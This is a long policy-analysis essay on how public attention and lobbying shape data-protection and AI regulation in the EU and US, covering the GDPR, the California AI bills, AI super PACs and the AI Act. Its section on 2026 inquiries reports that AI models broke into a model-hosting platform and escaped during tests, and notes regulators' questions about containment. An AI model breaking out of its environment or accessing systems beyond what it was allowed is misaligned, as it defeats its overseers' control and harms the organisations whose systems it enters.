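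For almost a year and a half, few people outside the industry noticed the proposed EU General Data Protection Regulation. *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Rossi, 2018) describes the lobbying during that time. Facebook's lobbying team was led by Erika Mann, who had spent 15 years in the European Parliament and had founded a forum where its members met companies such as Google and Microsoft. American officials told members of the Parliament that the law would cost jobs and make it harder to fight crime. One Austrian member said he had never experienced such lobbying.

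By May 2013 the Parliament's civil liberties committee had received more than 3,000 amendments. Lobbyplag, a project by digital rights activists, rated them by their effect on privacy. It classed 1,263 as weakening the law, 943 as strengthening it and 953 as neutral (Hildén, 2019, *The Politics of Datafication*).

Some members had copied their amendments from lobbyists. Five members on two committees submitted the same definition of "pseudonymous data", which matched a proposal by the American Chamber of Commerce, a business group. Companies wanted looser rules for this data, which has codes in place of names, even though other details in a database can often reveal who the people are. Members from the Green and Pirate parties copied amendments from privacy groups, so copying alone was not a sign of business control. But the privacy groups' closest allies came mostly from small parties.

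The law's supporters were pessimistic by then. Jan Philipp Albrecht, the Green member in charge of the bill, complained in late May that the Parliament was only watering down existing law. On 6 June Viviane Reding, the commissioner responsible, promised only that the new law would not give less protection than the 1995 directive it was supposed to improve on.

The next day *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* published documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme for collecting data from companies including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. Rossi counted articles in two leading newspapers from each of the five largest EU countries and found that the revelations tripled coverage of internet privacy.

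The debate also shifted from the cost of privacy rules to American spying, much as Schattschneider would have expected. Reding called PRISM "a wake-up call" and presented the reform as Europe's answer to it. An industry association objected that she was confusing two issues, because governments, not companies, were doing the surveillance. The association had an obvious interest in saying so, but it also had a point. The scandal helped pass the GDPR, which does not cover national security work and so addressed only part of what people were angry about.

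Conservative members who had been sceptical of the bill now wanted a clause against NSA surveillance. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament votes in favor of the proposed General Data Protection Regulation* (2014) records that the committee adopted a stronger text in October 2013, with only one vote against. Albrecht was surprised that members had taken only two hours to accept his amendments strengthening the bill. In March 2014 the full Parliament approved the text by 621 votes to 10, with 22 abstentions, according to the press release quoted in Statewatch's *MEPs tighten up rules to protect personal data in the digital era*.

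### What survived

To pass the law, the Parliament had to agree on a text with the Council, where national governments negotiate, and the two did not finish until April 2016. Hildén compared the main elements of each version with what lobbyists had asked for.

| Provision | Commission, 2012 | Parliament, 2014 | Final law, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, as a share of worldwide turnover | 2% | 5% | 4% |
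| Consent must always be explicit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate, looser category for pseudonymous data | No | Yes | No |
| Some duties depend on the level of risk | No | No | Yes |
| Privacy-friendly settings by default | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hildén found that public attention had little effect on the Council, which mostly agreed with business, and that the final law was closer to the Council's position than to the Parliament's. The law included the risk-based duties lobbyists had asked for and made it easier to reuse data for new purposes. But Kalyanpur and Newman pointed out in an article for Good Authority (2018) that it also kept the duty to report data breaches, which many companies had opposed.

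The row on pseudonymous data shows how little a scandal can affect the details. The Parliament passed the category lobbyists wanted while Snowden was still in the news, perhaps because universities wanted looser rules for research, which gave members a reason to support it. Negotiators later removed it out of public view. Attention seems to have had more effect on matters simple enough for a headline, such as the size of the fines.

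### How much Snowden explains

Researchers agree that Snowden mattered but disagree about how much. Rossi gives Snowden the most credit. He argues that companies were winning until June 2013 and privacy advocates won afterwards. In his view, Europe's culture of privacy can't explain the change because it existed before then too. However, his analysis ends with the Parliament's vote in March 2014, before the Council weakened the text.

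Laurer and Seidl (2020) argue in *Regulating the European data-driven economy* that the 2012 proposal was strong because existing data protection institutions had already strengthened privacy advocates inside the Commission. Snowden's disclosures then "saved" the proposal from being watered down by giving politicians a reason to distance themselves from business. On this view, a scandal can protect a good draft only if one already exists. Janciute goes further, treating institutions as decisive and Snowden's disclosures as one outside event to which they reacted.

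Kalyanpur and Newman (2019), in *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox*, agree with Rossi about attention but argue that the scandal hurt the companies so badly because they were foreign. Campaigners could portray opposition to the law as an American operation, and European companies that also opposed it suffered by association. If this is right, the same amount of attention would do less damage to a domestic industry.

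Companies lobbied on both sides of the GDPR, so it was not simply a fight between business and the public. *Choosing lobbying sides* (Atikcan and Chalmers, 2018) found that firms in finance and retail had reasons to lobby against the law, but that a large and varied group of firms on the other side had more lobbying power. Public attention may have helped one group of companies beat another.

Laurer and Seidl's account seems the most convincing, since it explains both the strength of the proposal and the sudden change in the Parliament. Hildén's findings suggest that Snowden influenced the Parliament more than the law. He probably still changed the law somewhat, because a Parliament that had already weakened the text would have had much less to bargain with.

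For AI, whether the companies are foreign may matter most. The leading Western developers are American, so by Kalyanpur and Newman's reasoning, a scandal should hurt them more in Brussels than in Washington, where they can present themselves as representing the United States in a race with China.

### Two California bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener regulating AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors every year. If a violation caused serious harm, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29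 September, arguing that it covered only the largest models and that its requirements didn't depend on whether a model was used in risky settings.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, largely on these ideas, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The new law has no shutdown requirement or compulsory audit, and its maximum penalty is $1 million. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation would have been about $10 million even for the cheapest model covered.

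SB 1047 drew more public attention than SB 53. Hollywood actors, Elon Musk and two of the best-known AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, publicly supported it, but it failed. SB 53 became law, with Anthropic's endorsement. These outcomes do not fit a simple version of the theory that public attention weakens industry's control over rules. The most likely explanation is that SB 53 was less demanding of developers and had the support of experts chosen by the governor.

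Culpepper's argument is about voters, though, and SB 1047 was known mainly to people who already followed AI. Polls showed majority support for the bill and celebrities backed it, but Newsom still had little reason to think a veto would lose him votes.

### The moratorium that lost 99 to 1

The fight over a moratorium on state AI laws fits the theory better. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Its passage was a clear example of quiet politics. The clause got so little attention that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known it was there.

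As the clause drew publicity, state attorneys general from both parties, Republican governors, child safety groups and musicians worried about copies of their voices objected to it. Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate, agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the clause. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

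The vote count exaggerates how strongly senators felt. Cruz himself voted with the majority, and nobody gained much by defending a clause that was going to lose. Most voters had probably never heard of it. Mobilisation changed more than salience did, as organised groups with their own stakes joined the dispute, including state officials defending their power to make laws. In Wilson's terms, client politics had turned into interest-group politics. That was enough to stop a measure, which is easier than passing one.

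The industry kept trying to control the rules. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, which needed no vote in Congress, telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. By then, investors and executives had also set up a fund to influence congressional elections.

### The super PACs of 2026

Leading the Future, the super PAC that made Alex Bores its top target in New York, began in August 2025, a month after the Senate vote. It wants one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund that had spent tens of millions on the 2024 elections, rewarding friendly candidates and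 punishing others. Punishment works mainly as a warning, because if one supporter of regulation loses badly, many other legislators may decide that the subject isn't worth the risk.

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has money from Anthropic and its staff. Two other groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, attacked candidates they saw as too close to the industry. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that groups wanting lighter rules spent $27.9 million and groups wanting stricter ones spent $44.4 million. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats. Industry money did not overwhelm the other side in 2026, contrary to the usual picture, at least for this kind of spending.

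The largest fight was over Bores. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The winner also supported AI safety laws, so Bores's defeat gave other politicians little reason to oppose them. The campaign had also publicised the issue. Schattschneider's argument implies that the side doing well in private should not have started a public fight.

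After that, the industry's groups became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the election that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge's sources attributed this to the public's growing dislike of AI. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. In that sense the industry was returning to quiet politics, because money in a safe seat can't change who wins but may earn the goodwill of someone who will vote on federal AI law, and few voters will notice.

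### Was it AI or the Democrats?

Leading the Future entered three competitive general election races and lost all three. It spent the most, $4.8 million, on the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance had ten different targets between them, and all ten lost. Democrats also gained more than 40 House seats that night, and most of the industry's losing candidates were Republicans, so their losses may reflect the swing to Democrats rather than a public revolt against the AI industry.

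Sorting Gage's list of candidates by party helps separate the two explanations. The table leaves out primaries and the industry's safe seats. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that supports AI development, is classed as industry.

| Backed by | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |
| Leading the Future or Alliance for a Better Future | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 6 lost |

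Predicting that Democrats would win and Republicans would lose would have been right for 15 of the 16 candidates, compared with 11 for predictions based only on which side of the AI dispute had backed them. In one Florida district the two sides backed opposing candidates, and the industry's Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat Public First's Republican, Scott Singer. Support from Public First hardly seems to have helped Republicans.

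Sixteen candidates are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the groups chose their races for reasons that may have affected the results. Jimmy Gomez, a Californian whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, was a Democrat, so the swing against Republicans can't explain his defeat. AI may also have contributed to the swing, since voters in many places were angry about data centres. A better test would compare districts with similar voting records, some with AI money and some without, and measure whether the swing to the Democrats was larger where AI was a campaign issue.

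Politicians will draw their own conclusions before that study is done. A legislator who sees the industry's candidates lose may conclude that its money is nothing to fear, even if they lost because the president was unpopular. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is planning for 2028. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won a House seat with Public First's support and will be able to vote on any federal law.

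### When developers ask for rules

Culpepper's theory is simplest when business is on one side and the public on the other. In AI, as with the GDPR, companies are fighting each other as well as campaigners. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has paid for much of the campaign for stricter rules. Gage reports that it gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, and Sledge notes that it did so on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections.

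In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block a training run it considered too dangerous. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his plan a developer that had built a much stronger model would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

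David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of its own regulation and uses it for profit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the normal purpose of regulation, because established companies gain when rules keep competitors out. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and start-ups would suffer most if he were right.

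The charge is plausible because compliance costs do not grow in proportion to a company's size. If audits, security and paperwork cost $50 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while a developer with $500 million would spend 10 percent. The larger company might welcome the rule if it drove the smaller one out of the market. The rule would then have moved from entrepreneurial politics to client politics in Wilson's table, with the same safety arguments in its favour.

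Amodei may also be sincerely worried about catastrophe while his company profits from the remedy, so looking for his true motive is unlikely to settle the matter. It is more useful to look at whom the rules would burden and what the company does when they go against its interests.

The wait between models counts against Sacks's reading, because it would mainly slow the leading companies, including Anthropic, and give the rest time to catch up. Federal power to block training runs is harder to judge. It would restrain the leaders if officials used it on the most dangerous models, but it would protect them if approval depended on procedures that only they could afford. Capture would be a much more plausible explanation for a bill that required every developer to hold a licence than for one that exempted smaller developers until their models reached dangerous capabilities.

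Anthropic's past behaviour provides evidence for both sides. While SB 1047 was in the legislature, the company asked for changes that weakened the state's power to act before harm occurred. It said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs only after some of those changes had been made. In the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although no law required this. A company interested only in capture would prefer to wait until its rivals had to stop too, but the delay was short and was also good publicity.

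The most revealing evidence would be what developers ask for in private. Lobbyplag showed what companies wanted from the GDPR by comparing their leaked position papers with amendments word for word. Researchers could do the same with a federal AI bill. Sacks's charge would look weak if Anthropic's lobbyists defended independent testing and the power to block training when those clauses were in danger. It would look much stronger if they traded those clauses for preemption of the stricter state laws.

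## How regulators change their proposals when the public is watching

Several studies have found that public opinion affects the European Commission, which proposes nearly all EU laws and enforces many of them. Voters cannot remove the Commission's staff, so its officials seem to have much less reason than elected politicians to respond when an issue becomes salient. If distance from elections protected technical decisions from public opinion, it should do so at the Commission. The studies disagree about when public opinion affects the Commission and in which direction.

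### Why an unelected body listens

The Commission's powers come from treaties that governments negotiate and voters sometimes block. French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed EU constitution in 2005, and British voters chose to leave the EU in 2016. Officials who want the Commission to keep or expand its powers therefore need the public to accept it.

If the Commission courts the public with strict protections, it risks alienating two longer-standing audiences, national governments and companies that trade across borders. Governments gave the Commission its powers partly so that short-term pressure at home would not stop them cooperating. The companies want one set of light rules for the whole market.

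Freer trade does little to win the public over, because its benefits arrive slowly and nobody can see what prices would have been without it. Making airlines pay stranded passengers is much easier to explain, and only a few companies bear the cost. Officials who propose such rules become what Wilson calls policy entrepreneurs.

Rauh, who devised the additive index of EU politicisation, also built a model on this trade-off. In it, officials weigh the risk of annoying governments and firms against the risk that the public will notice a law written for firms. The second risk is serious only when two conditions hold together. People must be arguing about the EU in general, which puts its powers in question, and the law's subject must be in the news, which makes them likely to notice the law. The effect of each condition depends on the other, which statisticians call an interaction. The Commission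 could ignore even a famous scandal if nobody disputed the EU's authority, and it could go on pleasing the industry if the law dealt with something obscure, even if the EU were very controversial.

### Seventeen drafts

Rauh tested the model on consumer policy, where it is fairly easy to tell which choice serves the public. When a toy hurts a child, for example, the law can leave parents responsible for reading the label or make the manufacturer responsible for the design.

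He picked 17 proposals with a broad legal scope from the 247 that the Commission had labelled as consumer policy between 1999 and 2008. For each one, he compared the main provisions with existing law and judged whether the draft moved rights towards consumers or producers. He also interviewed 41 officials who had worked on the drafts and checked their accounts against internal documents, lobbyists' position papers and press coverage.

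Seven drafts fitted the model fully. The table shows where they fall.

| | Subject of the law in the news | Subject of the law not in the news |
|---|---|---|
| **EU highly politicised** | Predicted to favour consumers: access to basic telecoms services, air passenger rights, consumer credit, food information | Predicted to favour producers: sales promotions, fireworks and similar articles, food supplements |
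| **EU hardly politicised** | Little reason to change course | Little reason to change course |

Six more drafts neither supported nor contradicted the model, and in two others something else had led the Commission to favour consumers. That accounts for 15 of the 17 drafts. The model is hard to test partly because nobody knows how much politicisation is enough to change a draft. Officials wrote four of the drafts when the EU was moderately politicised, and the model makes no clear prediction for those.

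Seven out of 17 is a modest score. All seven also come from the top row of the table, so comparing them shows only the effect of having the subject in the news, not what happens when the EU is hardly politicised. Better evidence comes from how single drafts changed while the subject and the department in charge stayed the same.

### Toys, flights and loans

The EU's old toy safety law left the detailed standards largely to industry representatives. The Commission's enterprise department defended this approach and kept it in its revised draft for more than five years. In the summer of 2007, manufacturers recalled Barbie dolls and other toys in several EU countries. The health and consumer department, which had wanted stricter rules for years, published its own figures on toy recalls, and its commissioner gave speeches on the subject. The enterprise department made concessions in the last months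 of drafting.

The 2008 proposal tightened the rules on chemicals in toys in direct response to the scandal over contaminated dolls. It also required producers to anticipate every possible misuse of a toy and banned toys in food, neither of which had an obvious connection to the scandal. Public attention clearly made the draft stricter, but less clearly made it more precise, since no manufacturer can foresee everything a child might do.

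The treatment of air passengers had been in the news all along. In the late 1990s, the transport department ran an information campaign about poor service but did not plan a law. In May 2001, airlines promised in a voluntary agreement to improve their service and overbook less. Even so, the department shortly afterwards proposed a law that would quadruple compensation for passengers affected by overbooking. Rauh attributes this shift to a change in the debate about the EU itself. Countries were ratifying the Treaty of Nice, which reformed the EU's institutions, and protests against globalisation had sometimes turned violent.

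The consumer department used the same peak in 2001 to toughen its draft on consumer credit. It had agreed a milder approach with the internal market department, and newspapers had reported on household debt throughout. It then publicly committed itself to covering mortgages and to requiring lenders to assess whether borrowers could afford their loans. The internal market department fought this fiercely, but most of the provisions were still in the proposal the Commission adopted, because a public promise is hard for a rival department to undo.

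Officials also softened their drafts when the EU became less controversial. In 2001 they planned a general duty on companies to trade fairly. During the quieter years of 2002 and 2003 they reduced it to a list of forbidden practices, although the press was still covering unfair online trading. In 2005 they considered making approvals for food additives expire after a set time, then dropped the idea as politicisation fell and producers objected. For AI safety, this softening may matter more than the initial strictness, because officials can take years to finish a technical rule and the public may have stopped watching by then.

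Consumer groups had asked for stricter rules in all but one of the 17 cases. They got close to what they wanted only when both of Rauh's conditions held. Officials under pressure seem to have adopted demands they had already received, which fits what happened to the EU's privacy law after Snowden. So the quality of a rule passed in a hurry may depend on who wrote the demands beforehand.

These results call for caution. Rauh selected the drafts to learn from them, so they don't show how often the Commission behaves this way. Twenty of the 41 officials worked in the consumer department, which had won some of these fights and may have liked to think that the public supported it. Consumer policy is also an easy field, because almost everyone is a consumer and wants toys to be safe. Rauh expected the Commission to hesitate on subjects that divide the public, such as migration.

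The Commission can also only propose laws, and the Council of national governments can block them. In 13 of the 17 cases, officials worked hard to find out what governments would accept. They dropped compulsory colour-coded nutrition labels because they expected governments to reject them. Rauh concluded that public pressure affects which proposal officials choose from those the Council might pass, a range that excludes some of the strictest options.

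### What other studies of the Commission found

A larger study supports part of this account. In *The European Commission is no longer technocratic*, Koop, Reh and Bressanelli describe their analysis of almost 2,000 laws from 1999 to 2019. The Commission's annual work programme marks some proposals as priorities, and proposals on subjects that mattered to the public were more likely to be marked. Hostility to the EU did not weaken this tendency, but it did make the Commission more likely to withdraw proposals.

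However, when the Commission prioritises an issue, it only promises to act on it. When public concern about migration rose sharply, the Commission under Jean-Claude Juncker gave migration more priority, but the concerned public included both people who wanted fewer migrants and people who wanted safer routes for them. Koop and colleagues show that the Commission works on what the public worries about, but not that it does what the public wants.

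Routine supervision shows a different pattern. Each year the Commission sends every member state recommendations on its economy and public finances. Reinout van der Veer and Markus Haverland compared these with the polarisation of opinion on the EU in each country, which they measured by kurtosis, as Rauh had. Where opinion was more polarised, the Commission wrote longer recommendations and gave a smaller share of them to social investment, rather than trying to appease angry voters by recommending more spending on them.

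Van der Veer argues that the Commission was strict in order to show other governments and the financial markets that it would not go easy on a country whose voters were hostile. This is Majone's commitment argument applied to a supervisor under pressure. But the more Eurosceptic countries were also better at getting the recommendations weakened in the Council and the least likely to follow them, so a regulator can protect its reputation for independence this way without changing much in practice.

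Yordanova, Khokhlova and colleagues (2024) challenge Rauh most directly in *Curb EU enthusiasm*. They trained a computer program on 117 hand-coded proposal summaries and used it to estimate how likely each Commission proposal from 2009 to 2019 was to extend the EU's authority. They compared these estimates with earlier surveys asking whether people wanted the EU to act in that area. Their main analysis covered 586 proposals.

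The Commission followed public opinion modestly. When support for EU action was 10 percentage points higher, the probability that a proposal extended EU authority was about 3.2 points higher. Contrary to the study's hypothesis, greater salience did not strengthen this link. In the main analysis, however, greater salience made proposals slightly more likely to extend EU authority, whatever the public's view.

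Disagreement seemed to weaken the link. Yordanova and colleagues calculated polarisation within each country and then averaged it:

polarisation = 1 − |share supporting EU action − share opposing it|

Polarisation is 1 minus the gap between the shares of people who support and oppose action, so a split of 69% to 31% scores 0.62. Above roughly that level, there was no detectable response to public opinion. In American polls on AI, voters' preference for protecting the public over promoting innovation, 80% to 19%, would score 0.39, and their 51–49 split on coordinating rules with other countries would score 0.98. The evidence on polarisation is fairly weak, though, because the overall interaction was not statistically significant.

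The result for mobilisation was clearer. The researchers counted the non-business organisations that had registered with the EU as wanting to influence policy in each area. Where none had registered, each extra point of public support raised the probability of an extension by about 1 point. The effect disappeared once their measure passed eight groups, and from 16, more public support made an extension less likely. They suggest that more groups bring more conflicting demands, so the Commission can't tell what the public wants or can't satisfy everyone.

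### Agreement matters more than noise

These findings conflict less than they appear to. In consumer policy, nearly all the campaign groups pushed in the same direction, and so did most of the public. A tenth organisation asking for safer toys strengthens the demand, but if five organisations want the EU to control energy policy and five want it to stay out, the tenth adds only confusion. Rauh's index also includes polarisation in its total, so it cannot show that polarisation alone reduces responsiveness, whereas Yordanova and colleagues examined each component separately.

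The studies also measured different decisions. A right to compensation for consumers need not give Brussels a new power, so someone can support the right and oppose the power. The audiences differ too. A regulator proposing a new law has a chance to win over the public, while a supervisor enforcing an existing law may care more about looking impossible to intimidate.

Rauh found that newspaper attention to the specific subject mattered a great deal, while Yordanova and colleagues found no such amplifying effect. The difference may come from how Yordanova and colleagues measured salience, which was by the share of people who gave an answer other than "don't know". Nearly everyone can have an opinion on air travel even in a month when no newspaper mentions it, so this measure can miss the sudden scandals that accounted for much of the effect in Rauh's cases.

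Public opinion on AI contains both broad agreement about dangers and loud disputes over what to do about them. An AI regulator will probably respond more to the agreement than to the disputes.

### General-purpose models enter the AI Act

The Commission organised its April 2021 draft of the AI Act around uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets credit. The draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Few people outside the industry were asking for such rules, so their absence fits Rauh's model. It supports the model only weakly, though, because the technology was also less capable then, and the Commission may have thought that regulating uses was enough.

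The later rules cannot be credited entirely to ChatGPT. Governments had been discussing general-purpose AI systems for about a year when the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days earlier, on 30 November, which was too recent for public excitement about it to explain why the Council's text covered these systems. That text applied some of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI to them but left the details to a later Commission act.

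In *How Distrust is Driving Artificial Intelligence Regulation in the European Union*, Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer (2024) argue that distrust plays a key part in moving a new technology from public awareness into politics and then into law. But they also mention the addition of foundation models, the large models behind systems such as ChatGPT, as a case where a technical development changed what the law needed to do. A more technical explanation fits that case better than distrust does.

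Public attention more plausibly influenced the European Parliament's version of the AI Act, adopted in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. ChatGPT was famous by then, and the Parliament added specific duties for foundation models. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and developers of generative models would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. But the Parliament is elected, so its response is little evidence of whether unelected officials respond to attention. The Commission had already made its proposal and was now mainly brokering between the Parliament and the governments.

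The strongest resistance came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models and proposed that companies regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France had a young AI developer, Mistral, whose advisers included a former digital minister, and Germany had another, Aleph Alpha. The three countries hold nearly half of the EU's population, so under the Council's voting rules they needed only one more government to block the law.

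Kalyanpur and Newman's point about foreign companies helps to explain the resistance. Once Mistral and Aleph Alpha emerged, the French and German governments had domestic companies to protect, and a rule whose costs had fallen on a few foreign companies now threatened their own.

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The table compares the main positions with the final law.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
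|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Required | Required | Required, with exceptions for some open models |
| Legal duty to assess and reduce risks | All foundation models | None beyond companies' own codes | Only models with "systemic risk" |
| Fines | Yes | Not at first | Yes |

The final EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's later threshold. In late 2023 this probably covered only one or two models, all from American companies. European start-ups avoided the heaviest duties for the time being, and the public got binding rules for the best-known models. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, so it could make it more precise later.

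Ordinary industry lobbying explains the November dispute well, as does Rauh's emphasis on the Council, but neither explains why the three governments got so much less than they had asked for. ChatGPT's fame probably helped the Parliament, because the Parliament had made a public commitment that would have been embarrassing to abandon. Political pressure on the Act continued, and governments later agreed to delay some of its other parts, but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on time.

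### The inquiries of 2026

Those powers took effect in August 2026. For the year before that, the Commission had planned to rely on warnings from a panel of independent scientists (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*). The powers arrived during a summer of alarming news about AI models. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed the break-ins by its Claude models.

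In late August, the Commission sent its first requests for information to some of the most advanced developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how they prevented humans or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored the models' use after release. A company that ignores such a request can eventually face a fine.

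Legislators had fixed the start date two years earlier, so the timing alone does not show that the Commission was responding to the break-ins. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, which was not the subject of the summer's scandal. This suggests that it would have sent some requests even without the break-ins.

The content is better evidence of public influence. By October, the questions on security included whether models ran in environments they could not break out of, according to Constantin. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient. On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on models escaping control and on AI that helps build its own successors, according to the European Commission. Public alarm had given the experts an urgent subject but had not replaced their judgement.

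Politicians were pressing the Commission to do more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. It also reports that von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to strengthen regulation, because doing so could harm Europe economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow.

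*Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, considered the existing law adequate for dealing with rogue agents. This compromise let the Commission show the public that it was acting without asking governments and companies to accept a new law. Rauh's model would predict a stricter proposal if the public was alarmed and largely united and the EU's own authority was in dispute. The Commission had made no such proposal by early December, but the toy safety draft also took months to change after the recalls, so it is too early to count this as evidence against the model.

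Van der Veer's work on supervision may be a better guide to the inquiries. Both companies are American, and the US government has resisted international rules on AI. Opening a case against them would show that the Commission was willing to enforce the Act despite that pressure, which matters to a regulator with new powers. Backing down could encourage other developers to test whether it will enforce the rules.

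So far the Commission has moved cautiously. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would confirm no more than that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisation based in the EU.

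Legal uncertainty, as well as political pressure, could explain the delay. It could hold up even a regulator that wanted very much to please the public. The lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies because the Act exempts research and the models broke out during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The coming months should help distinguish between these explanations. If the inquiries narrow as newspapers lose interest, the Commission will be behaving much as it did over unfair trading in 2002 and 2003. If they narrow after American threats or complaints from European governments, that pressure is the more likely cause. Interviews with the officials involved, like Rauh's, could show whether legal doubts had already decided the outcome.

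## How an issue becomes a matter of party identity

In 2026, Americans in both parties wanted AI regulated, but such agreement does not always last. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, campaigned for president on a promise to fight the greenhouse effect. Climate change later became one of the most partisan subjects in American politics, even as the scientific evidence for it grew stronger. If AI safety became as partisan, a rule passed by one party might last only until the other took power.

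### How party cues work

Few voters have time to learn how specialists test a frontier model. Most rely on party cues, which are signals from a party or its leaders about what position to take. This is often reasonable, because voters who agree with a senator about taxes and schools might well agree with the senator about AI too if they had time to study it.

An issue starts to become partisan when party leaders take visibly different positions and their supporters adopt them. In time the position becomes a mark of group membership, and people who disagree with their own party have to explain themselves to friends. People then judge new evidence partly by which side it helps. This can make sense for an individual, because one voter's opinion of AI has almost no effect on AI policy but may affect how neighbours treat that voter.

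In a 2003 study by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, students read about a welfare programme that was either generous or harsh. When the description left out the parties' positions, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the harsh one. When it included them, students mostly followed their own party, whatever the programme offered, and denied that the party had influenced them. The political scientist John Bullock found weaker effects in 2011. When people read a fuller description of a health policy, its content affected their opinions at least as much as the parties' positions did. Party cues probably matter most when people know little about a policy, as is usually the case with AI safety rules.

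Voters can also change parties instead of changing their minds. Edward Carmines and James Stimson argued, mainly from the history of race in American politics, that party leaders move first and voters respond. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, gives voters a larger role. On this account, as the parties' positions became clearer from the 1970s to the 1990s, people with consistently liberal or conservative views could see which party suited them.

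A few speeches by party leaders could quickly undo the agreement on AI safety if voters adopt their leaders' views. It should take much longer if voters mostly move to the party that already shares their views, because few people care enough about AI to change parties over it.

### Two vaccines

Some issues that seem bound to become partisan never do. *A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) compares the American response to vaccines against hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV). Both viruses spread through sex and can cause cancer. States across the country required children to have the hepatitis B vaccine for school, with hardly any controversy. After regulators approved the HPV vaccine in 2006, dozens of states considered bills to require it too, and all but one of them failed. At the time, more than 90% of 13- and 14-year-olds had already received the hepatitis B vaccine.

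Kahan and Landrum blame how the HPV vaccine reached the public. Its manufacturer, Merck, asked for fast-track approval, which at first limited the vaccine to girls and women because only they faced a serious enough risk, from cervical cancer, to qualify. As a result, many people first heard of it as a vaccine for girls of 11 and 12 against a sexually transmitted disease.

Merck then paid for a campaign to make the vaccine compulsory by state law. Merck worked through Women in Government, a group that religious conservatives knew for supporting sex education and opposing limits on abortion. Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered compulsory vaccination, and reporters found that Merck had contributed to his election campaign. The legislature overturned the order before anyone was vaccinated under it.

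Legislatures had long ago let state public health boards decide which vaccines schools required, so the hepatitis B vaccine went through the boards and campaigners had no bill to fight over. Parents could hear about the vaccine from a paediatrician they had chosen. Paediatricians mostly agreed about it whatever their politics, so parents with different politics heard the same advice. With the HPV vaccine, parents learned from the news which groups supported it and which opposed it, and some then judged their paediatrician by whether she agreed with their side.

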